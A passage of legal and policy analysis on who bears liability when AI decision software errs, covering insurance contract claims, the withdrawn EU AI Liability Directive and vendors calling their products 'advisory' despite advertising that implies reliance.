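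A policyholder is in a stronger position because she has a contract. If her policy covers a treatment and the insurer refuses to pay, it has broken the contract, whether the mistake came from a model, a nurse or a medical director. She doesn't have to prove the software was defective. The insurer may also have promised that clinicians would decide, and the surviving contract claims in the Lokken case are based on such a promise.

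The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but withdrew it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that EU lawmakers were split in October over whether to bring such rules back.

### Products sold as advisory

Vendors can also try to limit their liability by contract, for example by describing the software as advisory and making the customer responsible for checking every output. Such terms can matter a great deal for financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves the client to bear the losses of its AI agent.

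Such a term can be reasonable, because a vendor doesn't control a bank's cutoff or a hospital's staffing and shouldn't have to pay for every bad decision the bank or hospital makes. The contract can settle how the vendor and the hospital share a loss, but a patient who never signed it keeps their rights.

Whether "advisory" is an honest description of a product depends on how the vendor sells it and how customers use it. Suppose a radiologist takes six minutes to read a scan. The vendor advertises that its software cuts this to two minutes, enough for 240 scans in an eight-hour day, but the contract requires her to interpret every image independently. If that still takes six minutes, 240 scans would take 24 hours, so the hospital cannot get the advertised time saving while meeting the contract.

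Elish gives an example of such a mixed message. In 2015 Elon Musk said that Tesla's Autosteer was "almost to the point where you can take your hands off", but also that drivers must keep their hands on the wheel. Under the draft guidelines on the AI Act, too, a company's advertising can outweigh its terms of service.

The software's interface is also evidence of whether it is advisory. Software that shows its inputs and error rates, and makes disagreeing as easy as agreeing, fits that description better than software that prepares a refusal letter and asks for a reason only when the officer won't send it. Usage records may be the best evidence, because some vendors receive them. If a vendor saw that staff had spent five seconds on each case for a year, and it renewed the contract without comment, it would struggle to argue that it expected staff to check every output.
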